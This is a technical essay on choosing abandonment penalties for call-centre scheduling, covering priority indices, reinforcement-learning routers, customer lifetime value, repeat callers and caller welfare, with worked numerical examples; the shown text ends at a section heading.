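When callers' patience is spread evenly over a range, they become more likely to hang up the longer they have waited. Puha and Ward find that serving the classes in a strict order is still best in the fluid model in this case, although that order may be harder to work out. If callers become less likely to leave as time passes, perhaps because they feel committed, the best solution may divide the servers so that more than one class gets partial service, which no fixed ranking can do.

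Long, Shimkin and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Scheduling of Multiclass Many-Server Queues with Abandonment*, propose policies for general patience distributions and general queue costs. One policy calculates a target share of service for each class, then gives priority to the classes furthest from their targets. Another, the Gcμ/h rule, replaces θ with the hazard rate, which is the rate at which callers hang up after a given wait. The h in its name stands for this hazard rate, not the holding cost.

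### Setting the penalty very high

A natural response to these difficulties is to make the penalty so large that losing a customer is never attractive. This solves some of them. It handles the problem of the emptying queue up to a greater length, and it makes serving callers worthwhile even when the holding cost includes those in service.

In the overloaded running example, however, every penalty above 8 leads to the same outcome. Whether the penalty is 9 or 900, class B goes first, 20 class A callers wait and 2 of them leave each minute. The larger penalty only gives those abandonments more weight in the objective.

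It also gives waiting very little weight by comparison. With a penalty of 900, the controller would impose up to fifteen additional hours of waiting, spread over any number of callers, to prevent one hang-up. The callers who wait longer will tend to be those who are slow to give up.

A high common penalty leaves the callers with the most complicated problems until last, even if they most need an answer, because their calls take longest. Suppose the centre adds a third class with ten-minute calls and the same patience as class A. Its index is a tenth of class A's at every common penalty. At p = 100, the indices are 11 for the third class, 110 for class A and 202 for class B. To put the third class ahead of class A, the designer would have to set its penalty above 1,090 while keeping class A's at 100.

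A high penalty can also reward callers for threatening to leave. Suppose two A callers are waiting for one free server and nobody else will arrive. One says they are about to hang up, so the controller raises its estimate of that caller's patience rate from 0.1 to 1. If it serves the calm caller first, the other waits half a minute on average, at an expected cost of (1 + p)/2. If it serves the caller who made the threat first, the calm caller waits about 0.91 minutes on average, at an expected cost of (1 + 0.1p)/1.1.

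Without a penalty, the controller serves the calm caller first, because the caller who threatened to leave will probably do so soon and stop adding to the cost. When the penalty p is above 1, the threatening caller goes first. At p = 15, the expected costs are 8 for that caller and about 2.3 for the calm one, so even a doubtful threat could change the order. Callers who discovered this would have a reason to exaggerate their impatience, and those who waited quietly would wait longer.

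In lasting overload, the same threat to leave lowers a caller's priority instead of raising it. If the controller treats callers who threaten to leave as a separate class, their index falls from 10 + p to 1 + p, because they spend less time in the queue if unserved. Calls of both kinds last equally long, so a common penalty adds the same p to both indices and cannot put the impatient callers first, however high it is.

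## How fixed penalties behave in trained controllers

The break-even penalties in the running example apply to the best possible policy, which a trained controller only approximates. The controller also learns from a limited number of simulated days, in which penalties come late and are sometimes rare.

### A call centre with two members of staff

Li and Karunarathne, in *Optimising Call Centre Operations using Reinforcement Learning*, simulated an eight-hour day with two types of inquiry. A router sends each caller on arrival to one of two staff members, who have separate queues. Callers cannot switch queues. Each staff member answers calls in order of arrival and starts the next call as soon as the last one ends.

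| Mean time in seconds | Type 0 | Type 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Between arrivals | 100 | 120 |
| Patience | 300 | 400 |
| Call with Staff 0 | 120 | 190 |
| Call with Staff 1 | 150 | 170 |

The router loses 1 point for each second a caller waits and 1 for each second a staff member is idle. It loses 125 points when a caller hangs up or when it sends a caller to a full queue. Li and Karunarathne based the 125-point penalty on the average wait under random routing, about 126 seconds.

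They trained the router with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. Like the algorithm of Murthy and colleagues, PPO tries the current policy and then makes the better actions more likely, but it discourages large changes in a single round. *Zeroth-Order Policy Optimization for Scheduling in Queueing Networks* (2026) gives the formula for queues. The formula divides an action's new probability by its old one and gives no further credit for moving this ratio outside the range 1 − ε to 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2 and the old policy chose an action half the time, raising its probability above 60% in the next round earns no further credit. *Empirical Evaluation of Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Service Control* (2026) attributes PPO's more stable learning to such limits.

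Li and Karunarathne compared PPO with random routing and with value iteration, which computes a policy directly from a model of the system. They averaged the results over 1,000 simulated days.

| | Random | Value iteration | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callers served | 322 | 344 | 366 |
| Callers lost | 207 | 185 | 163 |
| Mean wait, seconds | 127 | 114 | 98 |
| Idle time of both staff, seconds | 7,849 | 3,600 | 2,032 |
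| Total score | −98,900 | −84,742 | −76,892 |

PPO lost 31% of about 529 callers, and random routing lost 39%. On average, 288 type-0 and 240 type-1 callers arrive in a day, and the staff can answer at most about 415 of them. To reach that total, Staff 0 would take 240 type-0 calls. Staff 1 would take the other 48, which would fill a quarter of the day, and then about 127 type-1 calls. Any router must therefore lose about 113 callers, apart from a few served in overtime. PPO lost about 50 more than this minimum, and random routing about 94 more.

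The difference between PPO and value iteration is harder to interpret. The value-iteration policy came from a simpler model, whose reward penalized expected waits and poor routing choices but not abandonment. Li and Karunarathne acknowledge that the different rewards hinder a direct comparison. The 22 fewer abandonments under PPO could therefore be due to the algorithm, the model or the penalty.

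### What the 125 points change

The router loses less reward if a caller with more than 125 seconds left to wait hangs up now than if they stay and get an answer. This is often true even of the first caller in line, who must wait for the current call to end, which takes between 120 and 190 seconds on average. The expected wait is below 125 seconds only when Staff 0 is on a type-0 call. The chance that the caller will hang up later does not change the threshold, because it lowers the expected wait and adds an expected penalty, and these effects cancel exactly. If other callers are waiting behind the one who hangs up, the router benefits more, because each of them moves up by one call.

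This is an inference from the reward, and Li and Karunarathne do not report that the router shed callers. The router has few ways to do so, because it cannot withhold service or change the order within a queue, and staff never pause while someone is waiting for them. It could send an impatient caller to the longer queue, but that would usually add waiting and idle time to its score. The published results do not break down lost callers by inquiry type, so it is unclear whether one type accounted for more of the losses than necessary.

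They also give little evidence of whether the penalty made a difference. With exponential patience, a class's expected number of abandonments is proportional to its total waiting time, so shorter waits and fewer abandonments are almost the same result. Compared with random routing, PPO reduced the mean wait by 23% and abandonments by 21%, while value iteration reduced them by 10% and 11%. A router trained on waiting time alone might have done about as well.

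The fluid calculation supports this. Without a penalty, each lost caller already costs 300 points in waiting for type 0 and 400 for type 1. The penalty raises these figures to 425 and 525. In both cases it is best for Staff 0 to take only type-0 calls and Staff 1 only type-1 calls, which leaves about 119 callers unserved. Staff 1's time becomes more valuable on type-0 calls only when

(300 + p)/150 > (400 + p)/170,

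or when p is above 450. Even then, the change would save only about 6 callers a day.

Random fluctuations matter much more in a centre this small. A calculation that includes the randomness of arrivals and calls predicts about 200 losses a day if the router always sends type 0 to Staff 0 and type 1 to Staff 1. That is nearly as many as under random routing, because one staff member would often sit idle while callers waited for the other.

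### A bank with 17 classes of caller

Ata and Kaşıkaralar (2025) used records of about 4 million calls to a US bank. They charged h + θp for each unit of waiting time instead of p at each hang-up. Their main test has 17 classes of caller, a 17-hour day and an average of 273 agents working.

Ata and Kaşıkaralar valued callers' time at $20 to $32 an hour, starting from an average retail wage of $24. An agent handles about 12 calls an hour, so they set each class's penalty at one-twelfth of its hourly holding cost. Losing a caller therefore costs as much as five minutes of waiting. Mean patience ranges from about 6 to 12 minutes across the classes, so in every class a caller who is never served costs more, on average, in waiting than in the penalty. They call this way of setting the penalty crude.

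Their controller does not learn by trial and error as PPO does. It starts from known arrival, service and patience rates, divides the day into short intervals and works backwards from closing time. For each interval, neural networks estimate the cost-to-go and how much one more caller of each class would add to it. Call this added cost D, which is the quantity J(x) − J(x − eᵢ) from the departure test. The controller gives priority to the class with the highest value of

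h + θp + (μ − θ)D.

A caller in service leaves at rate μ and a waiting caller leaves at rate θ, so the last term is the benefit of removing the caller sooner by serving them. If θ is greater than μ, the term is negative, because callers leave faster when nobody serves them. A caller who would add more to future costs then gets a lower priority, although h + θp still raises it. In the bank's data, μ is greater than θ for every class. One test variant reverses this for three classes, and another for four.

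For problems with two or three classes, Ata and Kaşıkaralar could compute the best policy exactly, and the learned controller's cost was within 0.5% of that policy's cost. They also built four problems with 30 to 500 classes in which every class has the same service and patience rates. The best policy for these serves classes in a known fixed order, and the learned controller came within 0.4% of its cost. The remaining six problems have no known best policy, so Ata and Kaşıkaralar compared the controller with simpler rules. The table gives average daily costs in dollars. The overload index ranks classes by μ(h/θ + p), and the third rule ranks them by μ(h + θp).

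| Test problem | Learned controller | Overload index | μ(h + θp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 classes, actual staffing | 1,154 | 1,158 | 1,259 |
| 17 classes, first variant | 1,470 | 1,624 | 1,532 |
| 17 classes, second variant | 1,396 | 1,678 | 1,443 |
| 100 classes, main | 1,382 | 1,490 | 1,410 |
| 100 classes, first variant | 1,343 | 1,458 | 1,415 |
| 100 classes, second variant | 1,337 | 1,454 | 1,467 |

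The index does well with the bank's actual staffing because the centre is overloaded between 7 and 9 in the morning. Work arrives at about 117% of capacity during those two hours, which produce 76% of the day's cost. In the other five problems in the table, Ata and Kaşıkaralar set staffing so that the load was 95% of capacity all day.

The two 17-class variants also change how patient some callers are. Ata and Kaşıkaralar reduced both θ and h for four low-priority classes and raised both for seven others, by 30% in the first variant and 40% in the second. Because h/θ and p stay the same, the index still ranks the four patient classes above the seven impatient ones. Reversing the order of the two groups improved on the index by 10% in the first variant and 20% in the second.

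The index fails here because it relies on the fluid model. In overload, doubling a class's patience rate halves its queue, and the number of lost callers stays the same. When there are nearly enough servers, queues come mainly from random fluctuations. Doubling the patience rate then shortens the queue by less than half, so more callers hang up. The index therefore underestimates how many callers hang up when impatient callers are served last.

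The learned controller avoided this mistake, but so did some hand-designed rules. In the two 17-class variants, the best of several hundred alternatives cost about the same as the learned controller. In the three 100-class problems in the table, where Ata and Kaşıkaralar tried only five simple rules, the learned controller beat the best of them by 2% to 8%.

### Experiments that change the penalty

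None of these comparisons shows what happens to each class as the penalty rises. Ata and Kaşıkaralar come closest with a three-class problem in which they halved one class's penalty and holding cost together. This moved the class from first to last in the overload index. The best policy also served it last, and the learned controller found the same order. The gap between the best and worst fixed orders rose from 8% to 83%, so the choice of order mattered much more after the change. But because both costs changed, the experiment does not isolate the effect of the penalty.

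Other recent work on learning includes abandonment but addresses different problems. *Reinforcement Learning in MDPs with Information-Ordered Policies* (2025) considers a fixed penalty for each job that leaves before completion. Its controller chooses how fast to serve a single class of jobs, so it cannot favor one class over another. *Admission Control of Quasi-Reversible Queueing Systems* (2025) has several classes, but it gives a reward for each completed service, and its controller decides which customers to admit.

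No experiment found from 2025 or 2026 varies only the penalty and reports abandonment by class. None trains the same algorithm separately with a fixed penalty, a customer value and a limit on abandonment, and compares the results. The evidence for how a trained controller responds to a higher penalty is therefore mostly theoretical.

### Discounting and the end of an episode

With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the weight a delayed penalty keeps depends on the length of a step. Type-0 callers in the two-person centre have a mean patience of 300 seconds. The router there acts only when someone arrives, about every 55 seconds, so 300 seconds takes five or six steps, and a penalty that far away keeps about 95% of its weight. If each step lasted a second, the penalty would keep only 5%. Li and Karunarathne do not give their discount factor.

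Discounting also reduces the weight of late waiting costs, which favors leaving patient callers in the queue. In the running example, a discount factor of 0.99 per second lowered the break-even penalty from 8 to about 0.5.

The end of a training episode can have a similar effect. Suppose each episode starts with all ten servers busy and no queue, and the controller receives no penalty for callers still waiting when the episode ends. If class A is served first, class B's queue gets close to its long-run length of 4 within a few minutes. If class B is served first, class A's queue grows towards 20, but after ten minutes has reached only about 13. A short episode therefore leaves out much of the penalty that results from making class A wait.

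The next table gives the penalty at which the two orders of service have the same total cost in the fluid calculation.

| Episode length | Break-even penalty |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1.3 |
| 30 minutes | 3.9 |
| 1 hour | 5.6 |
| 8 hours | 7.7 |
| No end | 8 |

With a penalty of 5, serving class B first scores better in half-hour episodes, but serving class A first scores better in a centre that runs without a break. The controller puts class B first because the episode ends, though the designer might conclude that the penalty is protecting class B.

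A charge for each caller remaining when the episode ends corrects this. He and colleagues charge h/θ + p, which makes the break-even penalty 8 for episodes of any length.

Published studies treat the end of the day in different ways. Ata and Kaşıkaralar charge $2.12 for each caller of any class waiting at closing time, to cover an agent's overtime. This is well below the cost of about $6 for an unserved caller in one of the bank's main retail classes. Their later model, in *Dynamic Skill-Based Routing for Call Centers with Transfers* (2026), also assigns a value to resolving a caller's problem, and it sets the closing charge to zero. In the two-person centre, the router receives rewards only when callers arrive, so nothing after the last arrival seems to affect its score. These choices should matter little over a full working day, but they could matter a lot if someone reused the same reward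 in short episodes.

### Penalties that arrive late or rarely

A penalty charged at a hang-up can come long after the decision that caused it. In the running example with class B first, the servers finish 14 calls a minute, so if a class-A caller gives up after ten minutes, the controller has made about 140 other choices while that caller waited. The penalty arrives just after the last of these choices, which may have had nothing to do with the hang-up. A learning algorithm has to average over many hang-ups to identify which choices made them more likely, a difficulty known as the credit assignment problem.

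The two-person centre has a mild version of this problem. When a caller hangs up between two arrivals, the simulator adds the penalty to the reward for an arrival event. The penalty is therefore counted with a decision about another caller, typically several decisions after the router chose a queue for the caller who hung up.

Averaging takes longer when abandonment is rare. Suppose one policy loses 2% of callers and another loses 2.2%. If hang-ups were independent, it would take about 40,000 callers under each policy for the difference to reach twice its standard error. If the policies lost 20% and 22%, about 3,300 would be enough. Hang-ups in a real queue tend to cluster at busy times, so both figures are probably too low. Raising the penalty does not make the two loss rates easier to distinguish, because it increases the difference and the random variation by the same factor. A higher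 penalty can also make small differences in waiting cost harder to detect.

The per-minute charge h + θp avoids much of this difficulty, because the cost appears close to the decision to leave a caller waiting.

But the designer then has to know the patience rate, θ. Someone who estimated θ at half its true value would charge only half the intended penalty, and more training would not correct the mistake. Only 2% of the bank's callers hung up, which makes penalties rare and θ hard to estimate. For the other callers, the records show only that their patience lasted at least until an agent answered. Ata and Kaşıkaralar used a statistical method that corrects for some of the resulting bias. A penalty charged at each actual hang-up needs no such estimate if the controller learns from real calls, but in a simulator the designer still has to decide how soon callers give up.

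## Charging the customer's lifetime value

A common penalty treats all lost callers as equally costly, although a firm may lose far more from some departures than from others. The designer can instead replace p with a value v for each class, or for each individual caller. The priority index then becomes

μ(h/θ + v).

Some researchers drop the holding cost and count only value. The objective in *Near-Optimal Adaptive Policies for Serving Stochastically Departing Customers* (2022) is the total value of the customers served before they leave. In overload, the index is then μv.

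Many firms already estimate a customer's lifetime value, the discounted future profit they expect from that customer. But v should be only the part of that profit the firm loses because the customer hung up.

### The loss that a hang-up causes

Write V₁ for the future profit a firm can expect from a caller if it answers the call, and V₀ for the profit it can expect if the caller hangs up. Then

v = V₁ − V₀.

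For a captive customer, who must call again, V₀ is almost as high as V₁. Suppose class B consists of mortgage customers who can't change lender for years. Each is worth 300 in future profit, but a hang-up costs the firm only 0.1. Class-A customers are worth much less in total, but a hang-up by one of them costs the firm 4. The index is 10 + 4 = 14 for class A and 2 + 0.2 = 2.2 for class B, so the controller serves the captive customers last and loses 4 of their calls a minute. If the designer had mistakenly charged total value, class B would have had an index of 602 and been served first.

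The low priority suits a firm that cares only about profit, even if hanging up costs the customers themselves a great deal.

Ata and Kaşıkaralar use the difference between two lifetime values in their model of calls with transfers, to set the value of resolving a caller's request. If m is the yearly profit margin on a customer, ρ the share of customers the bank keeps each year and δ the discount rate, lifetime value is

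ρm/(1 + δ − ρ).

With a margin of $75, 90% retention and a 12% discount rate, a retail customer is worth about $307. Resolving one request raises that customer's chance of staying for the year by an assumed 1.39 percentage points, which makes the resolution worth $4.74. Charging the full lifetime value would overstate this by a factor of about 65.

Ata and Kaşıkaralar calculate the 1.39 points without using the bank's records. The bank loses 10% of its customers a year, and they attribute a third of this loss to service failures because a third of the people in a 1995 survey by Keaveney gave such failures as a reason for switching. They then divide the result by 2.4, the average number of calls a customer makes each year.

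That last step spreads the loss over every call, including those that went well. Ata and Kaşıkaralar assume elsewhere that 31% of requests go unresolved. If only unresolved requests drive customers away, the same inputs give a difference of about 4.5 points, and resolving a retail request is worth about $15.

They also apply the same 1.39 points to every class. Their values range from $3.48 to $12.64 only because margins differ, so a captive customer gets the same value as one with the same margin who is free to leave.

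### Estimating the loss

A firm might try to estimate v by comparing customers who hung up with customers who got through. Suppose 20% of those who hung up close their accounts within a year, compared with 10% of those who got through. Part of that gap may arise because people already thinking of leaving have less patience for waiting. If 18% of those who hung up would have left anyway, the hang-up accounts for only 2 of the 10 points. In the bank's retail class, that reduces the estimate from about $34 to about $7.

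A randomised trial avoids this problem. The firm moves some callers up the queue at random and later compares the profit from them with the profit from the other callers. Dividing the difference in profit by the difference in hang-up rates gives the loss per hang-up, provided longer waits do not also drive away customers who get through.

Surveys of departed customers are a poor substitute because they leave out customers who had an equally bad experience and stayed. For example, the University of Toronto's *How much is that call worth?* (2016) reports that four in ten customers who stop doing business with a company blame a bad service call.

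The closest experimental evidence comes from campaigns to retain customers. The American Marketing Association (2019) describes Ascarza's *Retention Futility*, which argues from field data that firms should target customers by how much a campaign would help, rather than by their risk of leaving. The same distinction applies in a queue, because a caller who will leave whatever the firm does has a high risk but a low v. *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits* ranks customers by how much an intervention would add to profit after its cost. In two field experiments, campaigns targeted this way were significantly more profitable than those targeted with competing models.

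Trying to retain customers can make them more likely to leave. *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations* reports an experiment that encouraged some subscribers to switch to the plan that would cost them least. Over the next three months, 10% of them left, compared with 6% of a control group. One proposed explanation is that the offer weakened their inertia.

These campaigns did not vary how long customers waited on the telephone. They support estimating v by experiment, but they do not give a figure for it.

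### When the policy changes the estimate

A customer's future profit also depends on how well the firm serves them later. In the running example, suppose class-A customers call once and bring a profit of 4 if the centre answers. Class-B customers bring 2 per answered call and return with probability 0.8 afterwards, but never return after hanging up. Arrivals stay at 8 a minute in each class because new customers replace those who do not return.

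If the centre answers a share s of B calls, then losing a B caller costs the 2 from this call and an 80% chance of a return visit, which is worth something only if the centre answers it:

v = 2 + 0.8sv, so v = 2/(1 − 0.8s).

| | Class A first | Class B first |
|---|---|---|
| Share of B calls answered | 50% | 100% |
| Estimated cost of losing a B caller | 3.33 | 10 |
| Index of A | 14 | 14 |
| Index of B | 8.67 | 22 |
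| Profit per minute before waiting costs | 40 | 40 |
| Holding cost per minute | 4 | 20 |

The estimate of a customer's lifetime value depends on the policy in use and tends to support that policy. Class B customers do little future business with the firm when class A is served first, so losing one seems to cost little, but the same customers look valuable when class B is served first because the firm keeps serving them.

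The order reverses when v is 6, which happens when the centre answers five-sixths of B calls. A centre that began with first-come-first-served would answer about 60% of them and estimate v at about 3.85. The controller would then put class A first, and the estimate would fall to 3.33. A centre that had always favoured class B would keep doing so. In either case, more data of the same kind would not reveal a problem.

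In this example, the owner makes 36 a minute after waiting costs by serving class A first, and 20 by serving class B first. The estimate of 10 is misleading because it includes the profit from five answered calls, on average, but not the two and a half minutes of server time they take. In that time the servers could have answered two and a half A calls and earned the same 10. Serving class B first would be better only if each answered B call brought in more than 6.

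The problem remains even if arrivals are allowed to change. With class A first, 4.8 of the 8 B callers a minute are new customers. Suppose that number stayed the same after the centre switched to serving class B first. Returning customers would then push B calls above 20 a minute and occupy all ten servers. Profit before waiting costs would still be 40, but no A caller would get through and 80 of them would be waiting. Class B's index would be about 19, still above class A's 14.

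Afèche, Araghi and Baron (2017), in *Customer Acquisition, Retention, and Service Access Quality*, address this by modelling advertising, staffing and priority together. They distinguish a customer's lifetime value from the Vμ index, which is the value of serving the customer once multiplied by the service rate. In the running example, that index is 4 for both classes, so profit before waiting costs is the same whichever class is served first. They also define a policy-dependent value, which accounts for the other customers the firm is serving.

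In Afèche and his colleagues' model, the best policy ranks customers by functions of the Vμ indices that depend on the policy and the customer type, and it may deny some customers service. Simulations suggest that this policy is close to optimal in large systems with abandonment. They warn that marketing policies that ignore the link between customer value and service may reduce profits significantly.

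*Prioritizing Recurrent Services* (2025) studies two classes of customers that differ in how likely they are to return and how soon. Customers who call technical support about an installation seldom call again, but those who do call back within hours. Subscription customers almost always call again, but only after weeks or months. Serving the class that is less likely to return clears the backlog faster, but its customers who do return may come back while the centre is still busy. When this second effect is strong enough, no fixed priority is optimal.

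A designer can avoid estimating v separately by training the controller in a simulator where served customers return and each answered call earns its own profit. The cost-to-go then includes the later profit and the server time needed to earn it. This is difficult when customers return months later, because each training episode would have to cover those months.

### Repeat callers counted as new customers

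Captive customers who hang up often redial, but many queueing models treat each call as a new person. Suppose class A goes first in the running example, and 80% of B callers who hang up soon call again. The servers still complete 4 B calls a minute. If x is the total number of B calls, including repeats, then

x = 8 + 0.8(x − 4),

and x is 24. Of the 20 callers who hang up each minute, 16 redial and 4 give up for good. The records would show that 83% of calls ended in abandonment, although half of the customers eventually got through.

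The queue has 20 callers in it instead of 4, so serving class A first now costs as much in waiting as serving class B first. If r is the probability of redialling, a customer whom the centre never serves spends 1/(θ(1 − r)) minutes on hold over all their calls, and the index becomes

μ(h/(θ(1 − r)) + v),

where v is now the loss when a customer gives up for good.

This can move the captive mortgage customers, class B, from last priority to first. If 95% of them redial soon after hanging up, their index is at least 40 even with v close to zero, and they are served first. A controller trained on a fixed stream of apparently new callers would still give them an index of about 2 and serve them last. When they call back also matters, because a call on a quiet evening adds little to anyone's wait.

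In *Due Process on Hold*, Daw, Pache and Zhou (2026) model this feedback in Missouri's call centres for food assistance, where applicants must complete an interview. Callers abandoned 54.5% of calls on average. In the model, some callers who abandon redial within hours, others redial days later, and the rest never call again. An answered caller may also have to call back with more documents.

The centres' records do not identify repeat callers, so Daw and colleagues inferred repeat calling from court documents and from how each day's call volume depended on earlier days. One plaintiff had called ten times in three days. In their fluid model, the length of an overloaded queue depends on how quickly callers give up for good, not on how quickly they hang up. They show that the standard staffing formula, which treats every hang-up as final, recommends too few staff.

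A planner can also make the opposite error by counting redials as new customers. The 24 class B calls recorded each minute would then seem to require 12 servers, but 4 are enough once the centre answers every call, because nobody has to redial.

Unlinked records also distort v. If a customer hangs up and gets through an hour later, the records count one customer lost and another gained. The firm may then set the loss at the customer's lifetime value, when it lost almost nothing. It also penalizes the controller each time the same person hangs up. In the example, it would penalize the controller for 20 lost customers a minute when only 4 had left for good.

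### The case for priority by value

An overloaded call centre has to lose some callers, and its owner does best to lose those whose departure costs least. The controller cannot identify them from a fixed penalty. Suppose losing a B caller costs 10, after allowing for the server time of any later visits. Class B is therefore served first, and 2 of the 8 A callers a minute hang up. If A callers' values are spread evenly between 0 and 8, losing 2 of them at random costs 8 a minute. Losing the 2 with the lowest values costs only 2, so the owner saves 6 a minute for the same number of lost callers.

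Call histories can also help a centre predict callers' behaviour. Hathaway, Emadi and Deshpande (2022), in *Personalized Priority Policies in Call Centers Using Past Customer Interaction Information*, used records from a real centre to estimate what service, waiting and redialling were worth to individual callers. Their model allows past waits to change what a caller expects next time. They then simulated policies that set priority by predicted abandonment and redialling rather than by profit. Compared with first-come-first-served, these policies could reduce average waits by up to 29%, or the share of requests lost to abandonment by up to 6.3%.

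### Objections to priority by value

Smart Customer Service's *Are Companies Using 'Customer Scores' to Prioritize Callers for Service?* relays reporting by the *Wall Street Journal* that some companies answer callers sooner if they have a high score. The article describes the score as a measure of the customer's value to the business. Unless the score also reflects how the customer would respond to a bad call, a firm could be giving its best service to people who would have stayed anyway.

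The ranking can also magnify estimation errors. With class A's value at 4, class B goes first when its value is above 6. If B's true value is 5 but the designer estimates 7, B wrongly goes first and the total cost rises from 24 to 28 a minute. The owner's loss is modest, but the error changes which class of callers gets through.

Ranking A callers by individual value also raises a question of fairness. In the fluid calculation, the lowest-valued quarter never get through, however often they call. If the centre serves callers in order of arrival instead, it loses those who run out of patience, and they may get through another day. Profitable customers also tend to be richer, so the ranking can reproduce differences in income. In Ata and Kaşıkaralar's figures for the bank, a platinum customer has both a higher hourly waiting cost and a higher value than a retail customer.

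The firm also cannot learn that a caller's score is wrong if that caller never gets through, because it never observes what they do after an answered call. The centre can reduce this problem by occasionally serving a randomly chosen low-scored caller early. This costs some profit now but provides the randomised trial needed to estimate v.

Furman (2020), in *Models for Capacity Allocation in Anticipation of Time-Varying Demand*, presents a model that divides staff between new and returning customers to serve as many people as possible without letting abandonment fall disproportionately on either group. In simulations, it balanced the two groups better than common staffing rules did.

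## Charging the welfare the customer lost

Lifetime value measures the firm's loss, so captive mortgage customers go to the back of the queue even if an unanswered call costs them dearly. A designer can instead charge the controller for what the customer loses:

price = welfare under a reference outcome − welfare after leaving.

Welfare here is the service's value to the customer, if they receive it, minus their waiting cost. The reference outcome is the one the designer chooses to compare the departure with.

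Suppose an answer is worth 10 to a caller and each minute of waiting costs them 1. They hang up after 4 minutes, with 12 minutes still to wait. If the reference outcome is staying on the line, the caller would have incurred another 12 in waiting costs for an answer worth 10. Leaving saved them 2, so the price is set to zero, because a price of −2 would reward the controller for the hang-up. If the reference outcome is prompt service, the caller would have gained 10 but instead lost 4 in waiting, a difference of 14. The holding cost already accounts for 4 of that, so the price at the hang-up is 10.

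The value of leaving also needs a figure. The calculation above sets it to zero, which assumes that the caller has no other way to get help. If a web form would give them 6 of the 10, the penalty measured against prompt service falls to 4. Taylor and Wang (2025), in *Strategic Customer Behavior in an M/M/1 Feedback Queue with General Payoffs*, point out that some models need such an outside option, because without one it may be best to wait forever for a reward that delay has made almost worthless. They also argue that a waiting cost that rises steadily with time suits short waits, such as for a haircut. For a kidney transplant, they prefer a reward that shrinks with delay, because the patient's health may decline.

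### Measuring the loss against the controller's own service

Compared with staying in the queue, a caller with w minutes left to wait loses 10 − w by hanging up, or nothing if w is 10 or more. The penalty is therefore 8 with two minutes left, 3 with seven and zero with ten. But the controller largely determines the remaining wait, so giving worse service, by scheduling callers later, reduces its penalty for losing them.

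Callers who know how much longer they must wait and act in their own interest hang up only when w is above 10. The penalty for every hang-up is then zero, so the controller behaves as if there were no penalty.

Callers who misjudge the wait can still lose welfare by hanging up. If the centre announces a wait of 12 minutes when only 3 remain, a caller who hangs up loses 7. The designer will capture this loss only by using the true remaining wait, because the announced wait gives a price of zero. *Impact of Delay Announcements in Call Centers* examined a call centre with two priority classes and found that the messages affected callers' decisions to hang up.

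### Prompt service, first come first served, or an earlier policy

A reference that does not depend on the controller's current behaviour removes this incentive. In the running example, suppose an answer is worth 10 to every caller and each minute of waiting reduces their welfare by 1, the same as the holding cost. A caller who hangs up gets nothing, and the holding cost already accounts for their wait. The penalty for losing them is therefore the welfare that a caller of their class could expect on joining the queue under the reference.

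Under first come first served, for example, the centre would answer 95% of class-A callers, and the average A caller would wait half a minute, so their expected welfare would be 9.5 − 0.5 = 9. The centre would answer only 60% of class-B callers, and their average wait would be 0.4 minutes, so their expected welfare would be 6 − 0.4 = 5.6.

| Reference | Price of losing A | Price of losing B | Index of A | Index of B | Class served first |
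|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt service | 10 | 10 | 20 | 22 | B |
| First come first served | 9 | 5.6 | 19 | 13.2 | A |
| Earlier policy with A first | 10 | 4.5 | 20 | 11 | A |
| Earlier policy with B first | 5 | 10 | 15 | 22 | B |

The callers, their needs and the servers are the same in every row, so the choice of reference alone decides which class goes unserved.

With prompt service as the reference, the controller is charged t for a caller who gets through after t minutes and t + 10 for one who hangs up after t minutes. Both charges equal 10 minus the caller's welfare, so the policy with the lowest total charge also gives callers the highest total welfare. Serving class B first produces welfare of 140 − 20 = 120 a minute, compared with 120 − 4 = 116 for serving class A first.

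This reference still lets the controller lose 2 class-A callers a minute and keep 20 waiting, because a total doesn't depend on who bears the loss. The discouraging announcement also still improves the controller's score. By this measure it even helps callers, since as many get through as before and the rest waste less time.

With first come first served as the baseline, the controller serves class A first. Total welfare is then 116 a minute, slightly below the 116.8 under first come first served. A controller penalized for falling short of a baseline can therefore do worse than that baseline. The penalty for losing a B caller is low because many B callers would have hung up anyway, and it is no higher when the controller loses a caller who would have been answered.

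One remedy is to compare every caller's welfare with the reference, including callers who get through, and to give the controller credit when a caller does better than the reference. The reference then adds the same total under every policy, provided the controller cannot influence who joins, so any fixed reference would lead to the policy with the highest total welfare. Here, that policy puts class B first.

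Calculating the price under a frozen earlier policy prevents the controller from lowering it through bad service today, but the price still reflects any neglect under the earlier policy. As with estimates of lifetime value, whichever class the old policy prioritized keeps its priority. Periodically updating the frozen policy lets the controller lower the price through bad service again, though more slowly.

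### When it is rational to hang up

All these prices require an estimate of how much callers value service and dislike waiting. Hang-ups provide some information about this, if callers weigh one against the other.

*A model for rational abandonments from invisible queues* (Mandelbaum and Shimkin, 2000) assumes that callers weigh the value of service against the cost of waiting. A caller values service at r and pays c per minute of waiting. They cannot see the queue, but they know from experience how long waits tend to be. Let H be the rate at which the centre answers callers who have already waited a given time. Continuing to wait brings an expected benefit at rate rH and a cost at rate c, so hanging up partway through a wait makes sense only when H falls to c/r. With r = 10 and c = 1, the caller leaves when the chance of an answer in the next minute drops to roughly 10%.

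In the standard model with exponential service times and service in order of arrival, H never falls, so a caller who has waited a long time is, if anything, closer to an answer. Mandelbaum and Shimkin prove that rational callers in such a queue either leave at once if no server is free or stay until someone answers. They acknowledge that this contradicts common experience.

To explain why callers hang up partway through a wait, Mandelbaum and Shimkin add a small chance that the system has left the caller where nobody will ever answer. The longer the caller waits, the more reason they have to think this has happened, so H eventually falls. As an example of this in practice, the paper mentions that Conny Palm, a telephone engineer who studied callers' annoyance in the 1950s, used data from Stockholm exchanges where dialling errors quite often left subscribers waiting for a ringing tone that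 never came.

Suppose the centre forgets 10% of callers and the others have an exponential wait with a mean of 2 minutes. A caller with r = 10 and c = 1 will hang up after about 7.2 minutes. By then the probability that the centre has forgotten them has risen from 10% to 80%.

If the caller's loss is measured against staying in the queue, the charge for this departure is zero, because the caller no longer expects waiting longer to be worthwhile. Yet a forgotten caller has lost the whole value of the service. A controller that always serves one class last can put that class's callers in much the same position.

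Callers can also hang up partway through a wait if their waiting costs grow as they become irritated. *Rational Abandonment from Tele-Queues* (Shimkin and Mandelbaum, 2004) extends the model to such nonlinear costs. Even when each customer chooses rationally, the result may not be good for all of them. Taylor and Wang study a queue in which service sometimes fails and the customer returns to the end of the line. Letting customers leave after a failed attempt does not necessarily make them better off.

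### Whether leaving reveals a low value

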